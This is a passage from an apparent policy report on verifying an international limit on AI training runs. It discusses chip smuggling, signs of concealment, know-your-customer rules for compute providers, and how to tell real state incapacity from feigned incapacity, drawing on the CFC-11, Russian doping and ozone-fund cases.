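Other gaps do reflect deliberate violations. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. Court cases and investigative reports account for nearly 300,000, so if the median is right, more than half of the smuggling left no public trace.

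Mismatched trade statistics are another hint. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI calls the difference "consistent with" smuggling, but it could also arise because customs offices often record the origin and value of the same goods differently.

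### Signs of concealment

Inspectors who suspect State B would look for signs that someone tried to hide the run. The common signs all have innocent explanations, but further evidence can make those explanations hard to believe.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undeclared site | The owner never registered it, and the ministry did not know | The same ministry approved its power supply |
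| Altered logs | A software fault, a wrong clock or routine deletion | Changes in several systems that cover only the weeks of the run |
| Split purchases | Several real buyers, or one that buys as its budget allows | Separate companies that send their chips to one address |
| Shell owners | Tax, privacy or a joint venture with investors | Directors who work for the army |
| Refused access | No legal power to enter, trade secrets or unrelated military work | Refusal of records that the government already holds |
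| Staff told to stay silent | Ordinary confidentiality contracts | An order not to tell inspectors about violations |

Secrecy and complicated ownership often have innocent explanations. Nearly all AI companies tell staff to keep quiet about their work to protect their methods. Complicated ownership is also common. For example, Epoch AI notes that outside investors own part of some of xAI's data centres through joint ventures. If inspectors treated every shell company or confidentiality contract as suspicious, they would suspect most of the industry.

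The further evidence in the last column is stronger because it usually requires several people to act together for a purpose that is hard to explain innocently. A disorganised office seldom produces a false power log, job list and visitors' book that all agree. Coordinated falsification is much more likely if someone is hiding a run than if nobody is, whereas an accounting gap is common in both cases.

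Nobody has measured how common these signs are, but invented figures show how much they can differ as evidence. Suppose inspectors think there is a 20% chance that a state is hiding a facility. They then find a gap in its chip records, which occurs in 95% of states that are hiding a facility and 70% of states that are not. This raises the chance only to 25%. If they instead find dummy equipment installed to deceive them, which occurs in 10% of states that are hiding a facility and 0.2% of states that are not, the chance rises to 93%.

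The absence of any of these signs makes a hidden training run less likely. With the same figures, complete chip records would lower the chance from 20% to 4%, provided that the inspectors had checked the chips themselves. A lack of dummy equipment would lower it only to 18%, because most states that hide a facility would not use any. Inspectors can therefore learn a lot by counting chips, even though a gap in the count is only weak evidence of a hidden run.

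Recent smuggling cases include allegations of this kind of planning. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, a briefing on American export controls, describes the March 2026 arrest of a co-founder of the server company Super Micro and two colleagues. They allegedly used faked documents and dummy equipment to pass audits while sending servers with restricted chips to China. In a second case that month, prosecutors accused three people of falsely certifying that 750 servers were not going to China. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced the ownership of a company that imported $4.6 billion of chips.

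### Who did the planning?

Signs of planning are better evidence that someone broke the rules on purpose than that a government did. The defendants in the Super Micro case worked for a private company, and prosecutors could prove every allegation without showing that any government ordered the scheme. State B's foreign minister could similarly accept that someone had forged the logs and blame the rogue contractor for that as well.

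Inspectors would then need evidence of things that a contractor could not easily do alone. A contractor can forge an invoice or set up a shell company by itself, but it would need help from officials to post soldiers at the gate or exempt a shipment from customs checks. That help might come from one corrupt officer, so inspectors would also have to find out how many agencies were involved and how senior the people were.

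They could also trace who paid for the facility. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres cost about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, which puts the cost of a facility like State B's at roughly $760 million. Few contractors could spend that much on a secret project of their own. If the payments came from the defence budget, the minister would have to explain who approved them and what those officials thought they were buying.

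## What evidence would show that a state cannot police its data centres?

If a government says it could not have noticed a training run, outsiders can check most of that claim by examining its laws and staffing. An inspector can read the statute book to confirm that State A has no law on know-your-customer checks, and the ministry's payroll to confirm that only four officials handle AI. Neither check needs an intelligence service, and inspectors can do both before anyone breaks a rule.

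### What does policing a data centre require?

The table lists what a host state needs, how an assessor could show that it is missing, and where State A stands.

| What the state needs | Evidence that it is missing | State A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A law that limits training runs and binds providers | No statute, or one without penalties | Missing |
| A regulator that can enter buildings and impose fines | No such power in its founding law | Missing |
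| Engineers who understand power and network logs | Payroll records, or failure on a set of sample logs | Missing |
| A register of facilities | Sites with large grid connections that the register omits | Complete, with one site |
| Know-your-customer checks | Providers that cannot name who rented their chips | Missing |
| Access to provider records | No legal means to demand them, or requests that went unanswered | Missing |
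| Courts that act | Cases that prosecutors filed and no judge decided | Untested |

Some of these gaps excuse a failure better than others. A parliament can copy another country's law in a few months, but engineers take years to train and AI companies pay them more. The number a state needs depends on how many sites it has. Suppose every data centre needs two visits a year, each by two engineers for five days. State A's single site would take 20 days of engineers' time a year, and a neighbour or the compliance body could lend engineers for that. A country with 117 sites would need 2,340 days, or about twelve full-time engineers for visits alone. A shortage of engineers is therefore a better excuse for the second country, while State A's worst gap is probably the missing law, because without it even borrowed engineers could not enter the site.

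### Testing capacity before a violation

The FATF grades results separately because documents show only what exists on paper. An assessor of data centres could do the same with a few practical tests. The assessor could pick a large rental from a provider's accounts and give the regulator ten working days to identify the customer. The assessor could also compare the register with a list of buildings that draw more than 5 MW.

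Even the size of a country's data centre industry can be hard to establish. Mustaffa's *Sudden chill amid a boom* (2026) reports that Malaysia has 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 MW. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) describes the 117 as approved projects, and industry estimates put the country's capacity at 1,400 MW. The larger figure presumably includes a great deal of unbuilt capacity. An assessor would want a register that separates existing data centres from planned ones, because inspectors can visit only those that have been built.

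The most revealing test would be covert. An assessor would set up a shell company, try to rent 1,000 chips without giving a real name, and see whether the provider refuses and whether the regulator hears about it. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman ran a similar test for *Global Shell Games* (2012), posing as customers and emailing thousands of firms that set up companies. Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification. Firms in rich countries did worse than firms in tax havens, so a country's wealth is a poor guide to how it would do on such a test.

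An assessment made two years before a violation is better evidence than one made two weeks after, because a government has less reason to exaggerate its weakness before anyone has accused it of anything. The earlier assessment also gives the compliance body a baseline. If State A had fifteen officials at the first assessment and four at the second, the shortage resulted from a decision to move eleven of them.

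The United States has designed a scheme for vetting data centres, rather than governments, in advance. As Export Compliance Daily (2024) described it, operators abroad could apply for approval before American chips arrived. They had to submit their rules on physical and remote access, a logging and monitoring plan, a description of their network and suppliers, and their training procedures. Officials would also consider whether the host country had given assurances about secure use. A compliance body could reuse most of this list for providers, but it would need more than an assurance from State A, which might sincerely promise something it cannot do.

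### Why are cloud customers hard to see?

Several companies may stand between the owner of a data centre and the person who uses the chips in it. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, has a Malaysian subsidiary called Speedmatrix that rents space in other firms' data centres. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips to China, and reports have also linked it to Chinese users of chips in Malaysia. A Malaysian inspector who visited one of these data centres could find out who owned it and that Speedmatrix was a tenant. But even if all the machines were in place, the inspector would not know who was using them from abroad.

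Shell companies make it harder to identify the customer even when the provider asks. In June 2026 American officials confirmed that their licensing rules for advanced chips cover companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. Crowell's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) therefore advises exporters to trace a buyer's ultimate owners. This is hard for a small provider, because the chain of ownership may run through several countries that don't publish who owns a company.

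Remote rental also leaves customs officers nothing to inspect, because the chips stay where they are and the data and results cross the border over the internet. Such rental was usually lawful until November 2026. Freshfields explains that American export controls did not generally stop data centres from selling remote access to customers in countries that could not buy the chips.

A customer can also divide its work among providers. Suppose State A's anonymous customer had rented 667 chips from each of three unrelated providers instead of 2,000 from one. Each provider would have seen about 5 × 10^23 operations, half the limit. The run would have taken longer, because chips in different buildings exchange data more slowly, but no single provider's records would have shown a violation. Only someone who could compare all three sets of customer records would notice, and the three providers might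 be in three countries.

### From proposals to rules

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that compute providers check their customers as banks do. They wanted the US government to set a compute threshold meant to cover only frontier developers, and to adjust it over time. Providers would keep records on customers above the threshold and report high-risk ones. The government would also have to build its own capacity to design, run and enforce the scheme with industry, and then persuade other countries to adopt similar rules.

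*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) develops the idea by giving compute providers four roles: securing models and data, keeping records, verifying what customers report, and helping enforce the rules. A provider already knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, and it can often tell training from other work without reading the customer's code. This approach would suit State A, where the company has far more information than the ministry, but it works only if the company is honest and some authority can demand the records.

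By late 2026 the United States had adopted parts of this approach, mainly as conditions on the use of American chips. It had earlier proposed that American cloud companies verify their customers' identities and make foreign resellers do the same (ChinaTalk, *Can BIS Control the Cloud*). A rule on chip exports to China, published in January, requires the recipient to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures against unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026). Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that the government has put similar requirements into individual deals. The House of Representatives also passed a bill on remote access in January (Wise, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

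The broadest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

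"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At 40% of their theoretical speed, that many chips would perform 10^24 operations in a little over five weeks. The threshold is low enough to be useful for a limit on training, and State A's customer, with 2,000 chips, would have been well above it. The rule also adds together data centres that are networked to work as one, so it might cover a run split among three providers, but only if somebody knew they were connected.

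However, the American rule mostly concerns who the customer is, so a provider in State A could confirm that a client was Brazilian, comply fully, and never learn that the client had trained a prohibited model. The duties also come from Washington and apply to American chips, so they give State A's ministry no power to demand records and might not cover a data centre full of Chinese chips.

### Singapore prosecutes

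Singapore shows how much a capable state can do without a special law. After an anonymous tip, its authorities began investigating servers that were leaving for Malaysia and might contain Nvidia chips. The home affairs minister said the tip had not come from any country (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips fraud*, 2026). Prosecutors charged three men in February 2025. Chua (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*, reported charges against four companies in July 2026 and said that servers from Dell and Super Micro had gone to firms in Singapore and then to Malaysia.

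In November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, whose two companies had allegedly acquired 917 servers in 41 transactions. If each server held eight AI chips, as many do, that would be more than 7,000 chips. The main charges are for fraud, alleging that the defendants lied to obtain the servers. *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips* (Hess, 2026) reports that one defendant has pleaded not guilty. *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (Tan, 2026) reports that police have also blocked the sale of a house worth about S$55 million.

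Singapore would score well on most rows of the table above. Its police can follow money and its prosecutors bring cases. Its weak point was detection, since the investigation started with a tip rather than an official noticing something odd. Sales records would not have helped much. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's billings in one quarter, but products physically delivered there made up less than 1% of the company's revenue.

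Singapore also depended on another government for information. It asked for information about Super Micro, an American company, and later said it had "received limited information or assistance" from its American counterparts. If a compliance body found Singapore's evidence incomplete, it would need to check whether the missing evidence was in Singapore.

### Malaysia looks for a law

Malaysia's records have a different gap. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, explains that the country requires no licence to import AI chips, though since July 2025 it has required a permit for American AI chips to leave the country. The permit rule gives customs officers a legal reason to stop a shipment, but smugglers do not apply for permits. Without a count of the chips that came in, the government cannot calculate how many are missing. Malaysian rules also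 do not require data centres to name their users, although people in the industry think about half of the country's capacity serves the Chinese market.

The consequences became clear when Megaspeed returned to the news in November 2026. On 10 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence and no foreign government had formally asked for one. On 12 November he told reporters "I cannot see what law" would apply if the company had bought chips for its own use in data centres. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) adds that the government was considering a law to monitor data centres and wanted applicants to disclose each facility's operator, location and number of chips. On 13 November the ministry denied that it had cleared either company. Malaysiakini's *Miti*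 (2026) reports that the ministry was working with customs to find out whether any chips had left the country and, if so, whether lawfully.

The minister's remark is good evidence that Malaysia lacked a legal power, since an assessor can check it against the statute book. It is much weaker evidence that the country could not have created the power earlier. Malaysia approved data centre and cloud investments worth RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, and it introduced the exit permit within months of American pressure. Its customs officers also appear able to find chips. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that they found a suspected smuggling shipment in 30 servers.

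On 24 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related entities on its trade blacklist, and Malaysia's ministry had data centres warned not to host or serve them. By then bankers had paused about half of the financing for planned data centres. So the Malaysian government could, within days, stop providers from dealing with a named company, even though it had no system for learning who their other customers were.

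The rules in these cases are American export controls, so neither country broke an AI agreement. The cases are still useful tests of a state's ability to enforce rules, since a limit on training would require the same offices to find the same chips.

### Gaps in rich states

An assessor often looks first for the name of a responsible authority, and even some rich states have been slow to name one. The EU's AI Act gave member states until 2 August 2025 to name their national enforcement bodies. Denmark did so on time, while Italy's law took effect about two months late. Germany's cabinet approved its bill only in February 2026, after an early election had delayed the legislation. The government had long intended to give the main role to the Bundesnetzagentur, a large and experienced regulator of telecoms and energy.

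Germany missed the deadline for naming an authority even though it plainly had officials who could do the work, so a missed deadline is weak evidence that a state lacks capacity. Meeting the deadline is also weak evidence of capacity, since a government can name an authority on time and give it no engineers. These authorities would not be the main check on frontier training anyway, because the European Commission supervises general-purpose models itself.

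The United States has many skilled officials, but few work in the countries that receive the chips. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, have noted that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. At one visit a week, that officer would need more than two years to see Malaysia's 117 sites, assuming all were built, and would have no time left for Singapore, Thailand or Indonesia.

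A compliance body should therefore measure a state's capacity for the particular task. The United States can afford more officers, so its shortage reflects priorities. But while the shortage lasts, American officials will miss things, so their failure to report a diverted shipment is weak evidence that they approved of it.

### Customer, provider or government?

Once inspectors have confirmed a prohibited run in a rented data centre, at least three parties could be to blame. The customer may have lied, the provider may have deliberately ignored the run, and the government may have known about it, or some combination of these. Whether the law treats the provider's conduct as the state's own is a separate question.

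| Party | Evidence against it | Evidence in its favour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer | A false name or purpose, or orders split to stay under a threshold | It told the provider what it planned to do |
| Provider | It skipped required checks, ignored clear warnings or altered logs | It made the checks, and good forgeries fooled it |
| Government | Officials knew and did nothing, or helped | It had no means of noticing, and acted once somebody told it |

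Baker and colleagues would treat silence from a provider or host government as a sign of complicity, because they assume that either can be expected to spot a violation first. The tests described above can show whether this assumption holds for a particular state.

A government's silence about a violation is stronger evidence of complicity when an honest government would probably have noticed and reported it. As an invented example, suppose a complicit government stays silent about 95% of violations, while an honest government with a good regulator notices and reports 80% and is silent about 20%. Silence is then 4.75 times as likely from a complicit government, and raises a 20% suspicion of complicity to 54%. But an honest government like State A's might notice and report only 10% of violations. Silence would then be only 1.06 times as likely from a complicit government, and would raise the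 suspicion from 20% to 21%. Covert test rentals would let the compliance body estimate how often an honest government would notice and report violations, instead of guessing.

The provider in State A has less of an excuse for its silence. The customer used about a million chip-hours, which would have cost about $2 million at $2 an hour, a price that Baker and colleagues use for an H100. No law required the company to ask who was paying, but someone there accepted that much money from a stranger, and a manager could have asked. Inspectors would look at whether the sales staff raised questions and whether the company refused similar customers in countries that require checks.

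The payment is also the best way to identify the customer. Unless it was in cryptocurrency, a bank handled it, and banks in most countries have had to identify their customers for decades. State A's financial police may be able to get a name that its communications ministry cannot. If the money came from abroad, or the provider keeps its accounts at its foreign headquarters, State A will need help from another government, as Singapore did.

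The compliance body can watch what State A does after the violation. State A's four officials can write to the company, ask its banks for the payment records and request help from the company's home state. If the letters go out within a week and the company refuses to answer, the evidence points towards the provider. If the ministry has still not written after three months, a shortage of engineers does not explain the delay.

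## How can a state feign inability, and what exposes it?

A ministry that takes three months to write a letter will usually blame a missing legal power or too few staff. A government that broke an agreement on purpose has good reasons to use the same excuse. Outsiders find it hard to disprove, because most of the evidence about what officials knew and could have done is in the government's own files. The excuse may also bring the government money and advisers, and it gives it more time, since compliance bodies often allow weak states months or years to improve.

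*When do governments implement voluntary codes and standards?* (Walter, 2004) examines how East Asian governments adopted international financial standards after the 1997–98 crisis. Walter notes that a government that promised reforms in return for a loan often has an interest in blaming failure on causes outside its control. Outsiders then struggle to tell whether officials and companies are blocking a willing government or acting with its encouragement.

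### Three ways to look weak

The crudest method is to claim a weakness that does not exist. State B's excuse that its regulator was overstretched would be an example if the regulator's engineers had visited the hidden facility and written a report, and a single leaked document could then expose the lie.

A government can also deliberately underfund the agency that is supposed to enforce an agreement, since capacity is partly a political choice, as Walter points out. This is harder to expose because the weakness is real. An assessor who checks the payroll will find as few officials as the government claimed. The evidence that the government chose this weakness is in earlier decisions, perhaps a rejected request for more staff.

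A government can also pass the required laws and not apply them. Walter calls this cosmetic compliance "mock" compliance in *Governing finance*. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand were under intense pressure to adopt Western rules for banks and companies. Real compliance would have been very costly for the private sector, where families owned many firms, and politically difficult for governments.

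Walter expects governments to comply only on paper when a rule is costly for companies to follow and hard for outsiders to check. Publishing economic data is cheap, and anyone can check it on a website. By the end of 2003, eight of the ten major East Asian economies met the international standard for it. None had fully adopted international accounting standards, which are costly for companies and hard to verify. This contrast supports the theory only weakly, because a country that hasn't adopted a standard isn't pretending to follow it. Bank capital is a closer example. Indonesian banks reported average capital of 19.3% in early 2002, well above the 12.4% of American banks, but a year later the rating agency Moody's gave them an E for financial strength, its lowest grade. Because the rating covers more than capital, the mismatch suggests but doesn't prove that the banks were complying only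 on paper.

A know-your-customer law for data centres has both features Walter describes. Providers would lose customers if they applied it strictly, and a foreign assessor would find it much easier to read the law than to check whether providers obey it.

*Forbearance* (Holland 2016) studies non-enforcement in domestic politics. It defines forbearance as the "intentional and revocable nonenforcement of law", so the state must be able to enforce the law, choose not to, and remain free to reverse that choice. Holland's examples are Latin American politicians who tolerate squatters and street vendors, many of them openly, because it wins votes. In a survey experiment in Bogotá, described in *Voting for Forbearance* (Holland 2015), 60% of poor voters thought that a candidate who promised not to enforce the law served their interests, compared with 25% for a candidate who planned to enforce it.

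Forbearance towards companies is deliberate laxity, but it does not have to involve deception. A mayor who protects street vendors, for example, may want everyone to know about it. Forbearance becomes feigned incapacity only if the government tells outsiders that it was unable to act, which a treaty gives it a reason to do.

### A banned gas returns

The ozone treaty required all countries to stop making CFC-11, a gas used in insulating foam, by 2010. Reported production had been close to zero since 2006. But *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) found that the gas's concentration in the air fell only half as fast after 2012 as before. Based on a simple model, emissions were about 13,000 tonnes a year (25%) higher than before.

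Montzka and colleagues considered several innocent explanations. Changes in air circulation could account for at most half of the apparent rise. Old foam leaks CFC-11, but to explain the measurements it would have had to leak about twice as fast as fifteen years earlier. The gap in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had also widened by half, and an observatory in Hawaii began to detect CFC-11 together with other industrial gases from eastern Asia. They concluded that somebody was probably making the gas and not reporting it.

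*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) then traced much of the rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) attributed at least 40–60% of the rise to that region. Nobody has located the source of the rest.

Meanwhile the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, had bought and tested chemicals from Chinese foam companies. Its July 2018 report accused 18 companies of illegal trade or use. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) describes the EIA's theory that small manufacturers secretly went back to CFC-11 because new building standards and the phase-out of a substitute had raised the price of legal chemicals.

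China's delegation first condemned the report as "baseless accusations". The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Illegal CFC-11 production* recounts that within weeks the Chinese embassy in London acknowledged that CFC-11 had been found at one of the 19 firms under investigation, and said that the authorities had uncovered two illegal producers. From August to October, inspectors visited 1,172 companies and found CFC-11 in products from ten. In November, according to Yang, China admitted that its monitoring system was "extremely weak". It ran a second campaign in 2019, using portable detectors. Cooling Post, a trade publication, reported that a company was fined 700,000 yuan ($98,000) and its legal representative was sentenced to prison.

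Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes, or 26%, between 2018 and 2019, returning to roughly their level before the rise. Montzka and colleagues attribute about 60% of the fall, give or take 30 percentage points, to eastern China, and think enforcement in China and elsewhere probably caused the decline.

### What does the quick recovery show?

If China had still lacked laws and inspectors in 2018, it would probably have needed years to bring emissions down. It could clearly act once it knew where to look, but this alone doesn't show that it could have stopped the illegal production in 2013 and chose not to.

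But a state can be good at crackdowns and bad at routine work, as Holland notes. China Daily, a state newspaper, reported 14 cases involving CFC-11 between 2010 and mid-2018, in which the authorities destroyed 84 tons of the gas, less than 1% of one year's rise in emissions. Even the 2018 campaign found only 29.9 tonnes, at two production sites. These figures suggest that inspectors knew how to close factories but had trouble finding them. China also had no network to measure ozone-depleting gases in the air, and was only planning to start building one in 2021.

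Some producers may have stopped making CFC-11 before the national inspections began, perhaps because prices changed or local officials acted. Stations in South Korea and Japan track two other gases that may escape when factories make CFC-11. Emissions of both gases from eastern China fell one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did, which suggests that production was already declining during 2017–18.

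Weak detection seems a better explanation than a decision in Beijing. The foam makers saved money, while the central government damaged its reputation and risked the foreign funding it received for phasing out such chemicals. Local officials, however, may have known about factories in their districts and kept quiet to protect jobs. The atmospheric data cannot show whether they did.

### Russia's reformed agency and its old data

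Russia let outsiders rebuild its anti-doping agency but kept control of the evidence of past doping. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which sets the rules on drugs in sport, declared the Russian agency, RUSADA, non-compliant in November 2015. Richard McLaren, a Canadian lawyer who investigated for WADA, later found that officials and the Moscow laboratory had hidden positive tests, and that more than 1,000 athletes had benefited.

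Over the next three years, foreign experts advised RUSADA, British officials helped run its testing, and the agency got a new director. Much of this reform was real. In September 2018 WADA reinstated RUSADA on condition that Russia hand over the Moscow laboratory's data by the end of the year.

RUSADA did not control the laboratory, which Russian criminal investigators had sealed. When a WADA team arrived in December, officials said the team's equipment was not certified under Russian law, and the team left without the data. A few weeks later the obstacle was gone, and the team copied the data in January 2019, after the deadline.

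A whistleblower had already given WADA an older copy of the laboratory's database. When investigators compared the two copies, they found that hundreds of suspicious test results were missing from the new one. Many of the changes dated from December 2018 and January 2019, around the time of the failed visit. Someone had also inserted fake messages to make it look as if the laboratory's former director, by then a witness against Russia, had extorted money from athletes. Russian officials offered technical explanations for the differences, but a database fault could explain only the missing records, not the fake messages.

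Under WADA's compliance standard, which took effect in April 2018, the duty to comply is absolute, so a lack of intent is no defence. But aggravating factors make the penalty much heavier. These include a deliberate attempt to get around the rules, a cover-up or other bad faith, a persistent failure to make any reasonable effort to correct problems, and repeat offending.

In December 2019 WADA imposed four years of sanctions. Russia could not host or bid for major championships, and its athletes could compete only as neutrals, under conditions meant to exclude those implicated in doping or the cover-up. RUSADA contested the decision, and in December 2020 the Court of Arbitration for Sport cut the period to two years and relaxed several restrictions. The judges still found that the data was not authentic, but they considered WADA's sanctions disproportionate, partly because they wanted to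 encourage a new generation of Russian athletes to compete cleanly. They warned against reading the lighter penalty as approval.

WADA did not accuse RUSADA's own staff of altering the data. RUSADA's director, Yury Ganus, had publicly acknowledged the changes. He lost his job in August 2020 after an audit alleged financial irregularities, which he denied. Visible improvement at RUSADA was therefore poor evidence about the institutions that foreigners could not observe. WADA detected the tampering because it held an independent copy of the data. Data-centre inspectors could guard against tampering in the same way by copying power and network logs every month and storing the copies abroad.

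### Four tests and their weaknesses

These cases suggest four questions to ask about a government that says it is unable to comply. One is whether it enforces comparable rules well. Holland compared how 34 districts of Santiago dealt with unlicensed street vendors and with serious crime. Poor districts called in the police against vendors less often, but poverty was not associated with fewer arrests for serious crime. A general shortage of police would presumably have affected both. Holland urges caution because the sample is small.

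This test is weak because rules seldom demand exactly the same skills. An officer who can arrest a burglar can also move a street vendor, but a tax inspector can't necessarily interpret a data centre's network traffic. In *Enforcement Process Tracing*, Bozçağa and Holland (2018) suggest the more precise approach of following enforcement from one office to the next to see where it stops. In Lima, for example, the authorities evicted squatters from land belonging to the defence ministry and a mining company, but evictions that needed the cooperation of local mayors almost never went ahead. Similarly, if engineers report a suspicious training run and the report goes no further than the minister's office, a shortage of engineers didn't stop enforcement.

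An assessor can also check whether the state accepts help that would expose a pretence. Russia accepted trainers and foreign testers, who could improve future testing without revealing much about the past, but it delayed access to the laboratory. An assessor should therefore offer help that involves looking at original records. Refusal is still ambiguous evidence. Walter writes that resistance to outside assessment "inevitably raises suspicions", but Singapore, whose banks Moody's rated as highly as American ones, had published none of the IMF's voluntary assessments by early 2004.

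It also helps to ask who gains from the failure. Officials in Santiago told Holland that mayors of poor districts would lose support by acting against vendors, while mayors of richer districts would gain it, so both groups had motives that matched the pattern of enforcement. But somebody gains from almost every unenforced rule. Foam makers gained in the CFC-11 case, which does not show that ministers in Beijing wanted them to. The test is more useful when those who gain can influence the people who decide.

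The last test is whether performance changes once outsiders are watching. A ministry that starts answering letters the day after inspectors name it in a report could have answered them earlier. But attention can also bring a weak regulator money and political support, and violators may stop out of fear, whatever the regulator does. A government that knows about this test can also defeat it by improving slowly on purpose.

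### A state that courts investors

A hypothetical State C has 40 data centres and plans many more. It passed a know-your-customer law two years ago but has never fined a provider. Its regulator has four engineers. After a foreign customer carries out a prohibited training run, the minister says that four people could not have noticed it.

| Test | What an assessor finds | Innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
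| Comparable rules | The tax office audits every data centre's electricity use | Meters are easier to read than network logs |
| Help that would expose it | It accepts a training course but refuses covert test rentals | It fears that customers would leave |
| Who gains | Data centres pay 6% of the country's taxes | Every host state wants investment |
| Behaviour when watched | It fines the provider a week after inspectors name it | Inspectors supplied the evidence |

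Suppose each finding is twice as likely if State C is deliberately lax as if it is weak, and the assessor starts by putting the chance of deliberate laxity at 20%. Four independent findings would raise that to 80%. But these findings are not independent, because a government that relies on data centres for revenue has every reason to audit them for tax, whether or not it wants to enforce the training limit. If the tax audits add nothing to the third finding, the probability rises only to 67%, which is enough to justify a closer inspection but weak grounds for an accusation.

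The assessor should also read what State C tells investors. If its brochures advertise light oversight, the minister cannot easily tell a compliance body that oversight is light only because the country is short of engineers. A rejected request for ten more engineers would be even stronger evidence that the state chose light oversight, particularly if the finance ministry's reply mentioned complaints from providers.

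The compliance body could also lend State C ten engineers for two years, on terms that do not reward the failure. The engineers would need the power to enter data centres and demand customer records. If State C refused the offer without a good reason, it could no longer blame a shortage of staff. If it accepted, it might still ignore what the engineers found, so the compliance body would need to receive their reports directly and count how many led to action.

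## Can help be given without rewarding failure?

A loan of ten engineers would save State C the cost of hiring them, and other host states might then stop hiring their own. Economists call this moral hazard. A government that gets help because it is failing has a reason to go on failing. The ozone treaty has paid countries to comply since the early 1990s, so its record shows which precautions work.

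### What State A gains by waiting

State A needs $5 million a year to police its data centre. Suppose a working regulator would bring the country $2 million a year by attracting cautious cloud customers, and donors are willing to pay $4 million a year. The table shows State A's yearly gain or loss in millions of dollars.

| Aid policy | No regulator | Working regulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No aid | 0 | −3 |
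| Aid only while the regulator is missing | +4 | −3 |
| Aid only while the regulator passes tests | 0 | +1 |

Without aid, building the regulator costs State A $3 million a year. If donors give State A $4 million a year only while the regulator is missing, building it costs $7 million, because the aid stops. Paying the same $4 million for a working regulator would make building it worthwhile, leaving State A $1 million a year better off.

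Paying for working regulators has drawbacks too. State A has to find the first year's $5 million before any aid arrives. Donors also end up paying states that would have built a regulator anyway. They could exclude states that already have one, but this would encourage delay. For example, a regulator might cost a neighbouring state $5 million a year and bring it $6 million a year in benefits. Donors might then announce that in two years they will start paying $4 million a year for ten years towards new regulators, but only in states that still have none by then. If the neighbour waited, it would lose $2 million in net benefits and gain $40 million in aid.

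### The ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund

Industrialised members of the ozone treaty pay into a Multilateral Fund that helps developing countries comply. To qualify, a developing country must use less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled substances per person per year, so it cannot qualify by using more, but it can still gain by under-reporting its use. UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (1995) says that Kuwait blamed a typing error for a figure that put it over the limit. The committee wanted to know where Kuwait's large exports were going before it would consider reclassifying the country.

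The Fund pays only agreed incremental costs, meaning the extra cost of complying. Suppose a refrigerator factory has to replace a worn-out production line. An ordinary line costs $3 million and one that avoids ozone-depleting gases costs $3.4 million. The Fund would pay the extra $400,000, so the factory would gain nothing from having used the harmful gas. But it is hard to work out what the factory would have spent anyway, which its owners know better than the Fund does.

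In July 1995 the Fund's Executive Committee decided not to pay for converting production capacity installed after that month. Without this cut-off, an investor could have built a cheap plant that used CFCs, the main ozone-depleting gases, and had the Fund pay to convert it a few years later. For HCFCs, which replaced many CFCs, the cut-off is 21 September 2007, the day the treaty's members agreed to phase them out faster.

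The Fund pays for multi-year national plans in instalments. Each later instalment follows an independent check of whether the country has stayed within its agreed limits, and the Fund can reduce the payment if it has not.

The Multilateral Fund has given out $4.5 billion for 10,584 projects in 144 developing countries, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. Its budget for 2024–2026 is $965 million, of which $525.6 million is new contributions and most of the rest is money due or left over from earlier years. In 2025 it approved 286 projects worth $138 million (Multilateral Fund, *2025*, 2025). Seven developing countries and seven others sit on its Executive Committee, so neither group can outvote the other. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) reported that in July experts presented a first estimate of the Fund's needs for 2027–2029, ahead of negotiations in November.

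### Russia asks for more time

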